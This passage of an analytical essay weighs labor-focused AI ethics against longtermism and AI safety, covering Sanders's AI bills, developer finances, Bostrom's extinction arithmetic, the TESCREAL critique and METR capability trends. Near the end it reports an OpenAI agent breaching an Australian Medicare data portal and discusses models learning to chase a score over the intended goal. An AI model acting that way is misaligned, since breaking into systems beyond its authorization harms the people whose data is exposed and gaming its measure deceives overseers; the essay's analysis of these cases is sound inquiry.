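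People can want much of what Williams wants without accepting that premise. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that they take long-term risks seriously, but they want the debate to center on accountability rather than superintelligence.

### The case of Bernie Sanders

If talk of existential risk draws attention away from labor, the effect should be visible in politicians who take up both issues. Senator Bernie Sanders is a useful case because he investigated Amazon well before he took up superintelligence. In December 2024 he published the Senate HELP Committee's *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), an investigation of the company's warehouses. According to Axios' *Amazon manipulates worker injury data, Senate panel's probe alleges* (2024), the committee found that the warehouses had recorded over 30 percent more injuries than the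 industry average in 2023. Amazon replied that the committee had collected information to "twist it to support a false narrative".

Around the end of April 2026, Sanders hosted a panel called "The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation". The speakers included Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and the AI researcher David Krueger. On May 4, Bender and Hanna spent most of an episode discussing the panel, with Maréchal as their guest. Williams did not take part.

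Hanna's complaint was close to the one in the 2022 essay. She said Sanders made asides about labor and data centers, but then "he focuses primarily on the doomerism". Bender objected that he had jumped from a possibility that scares him to something that is already happening. Maréchal was more concerned with blame. She said people who compare AI to nuclear weapons forget that nobody thinks of the bombs as making decisions. In her view, the panelists put all the agency in a future machine and left out the people who build it and make money from it. Hanna likewise thought Krueger should have asked who connects AI to critical systems. She also dismissed his statement that the leading companies use AI to write almost all their code, but he was closer to the truth, since AI now writes most of it.

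Hanna may well be right about the balance of the panel. The broader charge, that Sanders had moved on from labor, is weaker, and Maréchal herself gave some evidence against it. A few weeks earlier, she had attended his press conference with leaders of nurses', teachers', flight attendants' and auto workers' unions. Apart from a few phrases about doom, she thought he was "really on point".

His bills also continue to address economic issues. In June 2026 he proposed a public wealth fund, financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. Sataua (2026) reports, in *Bernie Sanders says if AI is coming for workers, it should bring...*, that Sanders and Representative Mark Takano reintroduced a bill in September to cut the standard workweek from 40 hours to 32 without cutting weekly pay. The bill to ban superintelligence, which Sanders wrote with Representative Greg Casar, followed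 about two weeks later.

Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists nothing on wages or workplace surveillance. But the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules, and it threatens violators with up to 20 years in prison and companies with a "corporate death penalty". This is some evidence against the claim that talk of superintelligence shifts blame from companies to machines.

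Sanders is only one example, and he has the staff and seniority to pursue several causes at once. The ban is also unlikely to pass Congress. None of these three 2026 bills addresses the kind of harm Williams writes about, such as scoring apps, cameras in vans and the pay of data workers. Sanders's AI work on behalf of workers is largely about job loss. Axios' *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* (2025) says his committee staff's October 2025 report warned that AI could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade, an estimate that came from ChatGPT. Concern about job loss may draw more attention away from how AI companies treat their current workers than concern about extinction does.

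People in AI safety have the opposite worry. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Sun for 80,000 Hours, suggested that populist anger at AI, including a "misguided focus" on banning data centers, could harm safety policy. Sun called the point "very compelling". As an example, she said that focusing on data centers' water use would be a poor use of lawmakers' energy, but she did not say the same about jobs. She added that some people at the Future of Life Institute want to ally with campaigners who care about children or the environment, because those campaigners may have networks that safety researchers lack.

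Each camp suspects it is losing attention to the other, but neither has measured whether this is happening. Sanders's panel and his workweek bill are at least weak evidence for the allies' view that one politician can take up both causes.

### Would protecting workers slow AI down?

The essay also claims that companies would spread harmful AI more slowly if they could not exploit workers. Some history that Williams and colleagues recount supports this. In 2009 researchers released ImageNet, a huge set of labeled pictures that led to the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform had labeled the pictures, in some cases for a few cents a task, which let a large crowd do the work at a price a university could afford. At ordinary wages, the project would probably have been smaller or finished later.

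The leading developers' budgets now look very different. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on computing for research and training and $2.7 billion on running models for customers. The remaining $2.9 billion covered salaries, human data and everything else. Anthropic's computing costs have since risen to $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, which puts the growth at about fourfold a year. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes far larger plans.

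Human data is a big business too. *Feeding the machine*, an article on the industry, gives a rough estimate from investors and insiders of more than $10 billion a year, apparently for 2025, with about five companies paying most of it. The blogger ddkang estimates in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that human data costs more than computing. This estimate conflicts less with Epoch's figures than it seems to, because ddkang counts only the marginal computing cost of training, which is much less than a company's whole computing bill.

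By a rough calculation, better pay would slow a company like Anthropic very little. Suppose the entire $2.9 billion had gone on human data, which is impossible, and fair wages had doubled that cost. With computing costs quadrupling every year, the extra $2.9 billion would equal about three months' growth in the computing bill. If human data actually cost nearer $500 million, which is only a guess, doubling it would equal less than three weeks' growth.

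Much of the money spent on data work also goes to people who are not badly paid, since The Information reports that data companies now hire experts in medicine, law and software engineering. Raising a Kenyan data worker's pay from $2 an hour to $15 would transform that worker's life and barely affect a leading developer's finances. This weakens the claim that ending exploitation would slow AI, but it also supports giving the raise, because these companies can plainly afford it.

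Higher wages could even speed up the development of some kinds of AI. A company has more reason to replace data workers with feedback from AI models, or drivers with driverless vans, if it has to pay those workers more.

The claim is much stronger for algorithmic management. A law or union contract that forbids an employer from scoring drivers with an app ends that use of AI, however cheap the app is. Unions can also bargain over a technology without blocking it. Sun described how unions in American factories negotiated over new machines in the twentieth century. The factories still mechanized, but the workers won wage increases tied to productivity. She said most office workers today have no comparable way to bargain.

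Williams and colleagues also place much hope in highly paid technology workers, whom companies cannot easily replace. In 2019 more than 8,700 Amazon employees signed an open letter asking for action on climate change, and later that year the company pledged to reach net-zero carbon emissions by 2040. In 2020 Amazon fired two founders of the employees' group, hours after a colleague invited office staff to hear warehouse workers talk about their conditions. The National Labor Relations Board found the firings illegal. Williams and colleagues conclude that executives most fear solidarity between well-paid and badly paid workers.

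If any workers can slow down a leading AI developer, its own researchers and engineers probably can. Some have begun to try. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported Sanders's ban in September 2026, citing the danger of superintelligence.

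## How does her view differ from longtermism and AI safety, and what do their defenders reply?

Williams and the engineers who want to ban superintelligence would both restrain AI companies, but they disagree about how real the danger is and who causes the harm. Longtermists would also disagree with her about how much future people count. The philosophical case against longtermism comes mostly from her DAIR colleagues and from academics, and she may not accept all of it.

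### Future people

In 2013 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a calculation that critics of longtermism still quote:

1. Earth stays habitable for another billion years, with at least a billion people on it at any time.
2. If each person lives for a century, that makes 10¹⁶ future lives, or ten million billion.
3. Some action lowers the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, which is one in 100 million.
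4. Multiplying the two gives an expected gain of 100 million lives.

"Expected" means an average weighted by probability. The action will almost certainly make no difference, but it has a tiny chance of saving all future people. Bostrom called 10¹⁶ conservative because it leaves out space colonies and minds that run on computers.

Suppose a new law benefited each of Amazon's roughly 250,000 American drivers as much as a whole extra life would, which is a far too generous assumption. By Bostrom's arithmetic, the law would do as much good as cutting the risk of extinction by one in 40 billion, a change too small for anyone to detect. How badly Amazon treats its drivers hardly affects the comparison, because the number of future people is so large.

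Loi and colleagues object to the method because the probabilities are opinions about something unprecedented, so the result is less exact than it looks. They also favor ethical views on which benefits to some people cannot simply outweigh violations of other people's rights. On such a view, unpaid wages are a debt, and the amount Amazon owes doesn't depend on how many people might live in the distant future.

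They add that longtermists may neglect dangers with complicated causes. For example, human rights violations could weaken democracies, which might then fail to cooperate against a catastrophe. That is plausible, but it also shows that the arithmetic rules out very little. If labor abuses raised the risk of extinction by one in 100 million in this way, ending them would also be worth 100 million lives, and nobody could check whether the abuses had raised the risk at all.

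The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that estimates like Bostrom's are inflated, starting with how they treat risk over time. As a rough example, if the risk of extinction were 1 percent in every century, humanity could expect to last about 100 more centuries. With a billion people alive at a time, that is about 100 billion future lives, and Bostrom's tiny cut in risk would be worth about 1,000 lives. The law for drivers would then clearly be worth more. Longtermists can answer that the risk may fall sharply once humanity gets through a dangerous period, which would restore much of Bostrom's larger estimate. The comparison therefore depends on a guess about how safe the distant future will be.

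### The TESCREAL critique

Gebru and Torres criticize the movements in which such calculations are popular. In a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, they grouped seven of them under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, supporters of the first four look forward to technology that lets people, or their successors, outgrow human limits. Rationalists try to improve how people reason.

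*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarizes Gebru and Torres's paper as connecting all seven ideologies to transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists developed. Gebru and Torres find discriminatory attitudes and a preoccupation with IQ in the same circles today. They argue that these ideologies drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, but concede that not everyone in the race holds such views.

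Gebru and Torres argue that companies avoid blame for exploiting workers by describing AI as humanlike. They also argue that calling AGI a safety issue lets companies pose as humanity's protectors while selling unsafe products. On DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page about their paper, they accuse the AGI movement of using the language of safety "to evade accountability".

Gebru objected to these ideas before the acronym existed. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of an event with Torres, she recalls an acquaintance who had been to an effective altruism conference more than ten years earlier. This person told her that even a tiny chance of a superintelligence wiping us out mattered more than anything else, because so many people could live in the future. She thought this was ridiculous, but she could avoid the people who believed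 it. She decided to write about them once they were funding companies such as Anthropic and, as she saw it, getting in the way of her work.

The history may help to explain why some rich people want AGI, but it isn't evidence about whether AGI would be dangerous. Nor does transhumanism's connection to eugenics affect whether Bostrom's multiplication is right. The charge about accountability is stronger because it concerns what companies do now.

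Williams, who was not a co-author, discussed TESCREAL on a podcast in October 2025. The host wrote the episode's published description, so the description is poor evidence of which parts she accepts.

The writer Ozy Brennan replied to Torres and Gebru in the Asterisk article *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. Brennan agrees that the acronym exposes assumptions shared by people who oppose each other. For example, Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both think AI will largely determine humanity's future. Brennan denies that these shared assumptions make the seven movements one ideology, since plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists.

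Brennan also argues in *The TESCREAL Bungle* that philosophers in these movements mostly treat arguments from tiny probabilities as paradoxes to solve. People who have changed careers over AI generally expect it to become dangerous within decades, and few if any did so because of a one-in-a-billion chance. Large funders such as Open Philanthropy divide their money between people alive now and future generations, which they would be unlikely to do if they followed Bostrom's arithmetic strictly.

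Brennan concludes that Torres and the longtermists disagree about facts, and that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it." That is nearly right if the risk is 10 percent, but if it is one in 100 million, the answer depends entirely on the philosophy. Brennan also spends much of the essay on Torres's calls to halt technological innovation and economic growth, which have little to do with Williams, who wants regulators and fair pay. Brennan does not address the argument about workers.

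Crary (2026), in *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, gives a reason why longtermists might overlook workers. She argues that people who add up wellbeing from an abstract viewpoint miss injustices that can be recognized only by knowing their history. Her description of AI safety is less fair. She says it addresses only a rogue AGI and leaves out worker exploitation, and that those who fear AGI still think building it matters more than justice. But she also mentions that Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, so the last claim is not true of him, at least.

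### People alive now

The expected death toll is very large even counting only people already born. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10 percent for the risk of human extinction within a decade, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026). With about 8 billion people alive today, a 10 percent chance that everyone dies amounts to 800 million expected deaths. The people at risk include Amazon drivers and data workers in Kenya.

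Hubinger's figure is one researcher's judgment, so the objection that such probabilities are only opinions applies to it too. Hubinger also considers current models low-risk. But the conclusion does not depend on the exact number, because a probability 100 times lower would still mean 8 million expected deaths.

A safety policy should be judged by how much it would reduce the risk of extinction. Cutting that risk from 10 percent to 9 would save 80 million expected lives among people now living, but a policy that left it at 10 percent would save nobody. Labor policy has an advantage because a law that makes Amazon pay for homework would plainly help drivers, while nobody knows how much a given safety measure would reduce the risk of extinction.

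The case for AI safety therefore needs only two premises: that the deaths of people now alive would be terrible, and that the risk is more than negligible. Most people could accept both in principle. Williams has given no sign of rejecting the first. Her dispute with AI safety, as distinct from longtermism, is mainly about whether the risk is more than negligible.

### Is superintelligence far off?

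The 2022 essay's description of superintelligent machines as "far from reality" is much harder to defend now. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. That length was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, and that the length is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would grow tenfold in a year, to nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

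Most of METR's tasks involve software, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, while much of people's work is messier. The trend could also slow down, and a very capable system would not necessarily harm anyone. METR's results therefore do not prove that superintelligence is close, but anyone who calls it remote now has to explain why they think so despite those results.

As recently as April 2026, Crary explained that she doubted language models would become "agentic", by which she meant able to step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. Models already work as agents in the ordinary sense, carrying out long tasks with little supervision. They may or may not reflect on their reasons, but a system can break into a computer without doing so.

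Most of Williams's case survives if the premise about superintelligence fails:

- Her evidence about scoring apps, unpaid homework and cameras does not depend on what AI will be able to do later.
- Her call for AI ethics to put labor at its center survives too, because it concerns one field's priorities.
- The contrast between "real risks" and superintelligence does not survive. Without it, the distraction argument becomes a complaint that existential risk gets more than its share of attention, and she would have to say what share it deserves.

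AI progress may also undermine her hopes for organizing highly paid technology workers. If AI can do more of their work, employers will have less to fear from a walkout. This gives a labor organizer her own reason to take forecasts about AI seriously.

### Who causes the harm?

Williams and Miceli trace every harm from AI to deliberate human decisions motivated by greed, which they call "an addiction to wealth and power." In the Booker article, Williams likewise blames algorithmic bias on developers and their employers.

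AI safety researchers worry about harm that nobody intended. Developers cannot write down everything they want from a model, so they train it to score well on some measure of success. The model may learn to score well in a way they did not want, and they may not notice until someone is using it.

An incident in Australia tests both views. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

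Probably nobody at OpenAI told the agent to break in. If so, the breach was not a deliberate decision in the ordinary sense, and the safety researchers' description fits it better. Williams and Miceli could answer that OpenAI decided to build the agent, run it and give it enough freedom to reach the portal. That is a good argument for holding OpenAI responsible, because someone who takes a risk with other people's data can be to blame without wanting the harm, and the law often treats carelessness that way. But it doesn't explain the cause of the breach well, because deciding to take a risk is different from deciding to do the damage.

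The remedy depends on the cause of the harm. If companies cause harm because it is profitable, fines, liability and stronger unions should reduce it. Those would help with accidents too, since a company that has to pay for a breach will try harder to prevent one. But a well-intentioned company could still release an agent it does not understand. Preventing that takes technical work on testing and monitoring, which Williams and Miceli do not discuss. They propose fair pay, enforceable labor standards, and the right to know about and refuse the use of one's data.

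Some of the best evidence from Williams's research fits the safety researchers' account. Probably no one at Amazon wanted Mentor to punish Pablo, the driver who braked to avoid a truck. The software scored drivers on a rough substitute for safe driving, and Pablo learned to put his score first. AI safety researchers worry about the same kind of failure in far more powerful systems, where an AI model is the one being scored and learns to pursue the score over the intended goal.

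But Pablo's case also supports Williams. Although the flaw in the measure was probably an accident, people at Amazon and its contractor could have corrected his score after the camera footage cleared him, and apparently did not.

### Testing AI before release

In her Visible Magazine article, Williams proposed requiring federal approval before AI is released, and many people in AI safety want roughly the same for the most powerful models. She compared AI with medicines, which must meet a demanding standard in the United States. A drug company has to show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it, and needs the regulator's permission even to begin human trials. AI rules that followed this pattern would also cover models that companies use internally before release, which are a serious concern in AI safety.

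However, regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, and a general-purpose AI model has no single intended use. In an abstract reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can properly test an undefined system such as AGI for safety. They want developers to build systems with a defined purpose instead. Taken strictly, their argument implies that a regulator following Williams's proposal could approve Mentor for scoring drivers but could not approve ChatGPT for everything people do with it. Someone in AI safety might welcome that result because it would keep the most general systems off the market.

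Current American policy is narrower. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaims any licensing requirement. But the Commerce Department then used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for several weeks, and Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats the result as licensing in practice. Neither this arrangement nor Sanders's bill would make Amazon test Mentor.

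One agency could do both jobs, though the tests would differ. For a driver-scoring app, it could require a trial at a few warehouses and compare crashes, injuries and false penalties with those at warehouses without the app. For a frontier model, it would look for abilities such as breaking into computers. METR's title warns that such abilities are getting harder to measure. Williams would presumably want workers to have a say in the tests. In the same article, she compares discussing AI's harms only with company heads to trusting the research of oil and tobacco executives.

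Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher make the general case for this kind of cooperation in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (2023). They want people to separate the assessment of particular risks from the politics of risk, and warn that otherwise society may manage neither short-term nor long-term risks. The 2022 essay mixes the two. Whether superintelligence is far off is a question about a risk, while the charge of distraction is about politics, so someone can be wrong about one and right about the other.

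Loi and colleagues doubt that the two sides can work together while longtermists treat extinction as overwhelmingly more important than any present harm. This is a fair objection to an alliance with someone who fully accepts Bostrom's arithmetic. It is much weaker against an alliance with people who fear for those alive today, because for them a future harm doesn't automatically outweigh a present one.

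The two camps disagreed sharply over the "pause" letter of March 2023, although both wanted regulation. In the letter, the Future of Life Institute called for a halt of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, along with new regulators, outside audits and liability for harm. Gebru, Bender and two co-authors replied in a statement that DAIR published and Williams did not sign. They agreed with some of the recommendations, such as marking AI-generated media, but objected that the letter ignored present harms, including the exploitation of workers. They called longtermism a dangerous ideology and asked for rules on transparency, accountability and labor.

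The two sets of demands are compatible, but neither would achieve what the other side most wants. A company could disclose its training data, accept liability and pay its data workers well while building a superintelligence, or it could obey the pause and keep paying people in Kenya $2 an hour.
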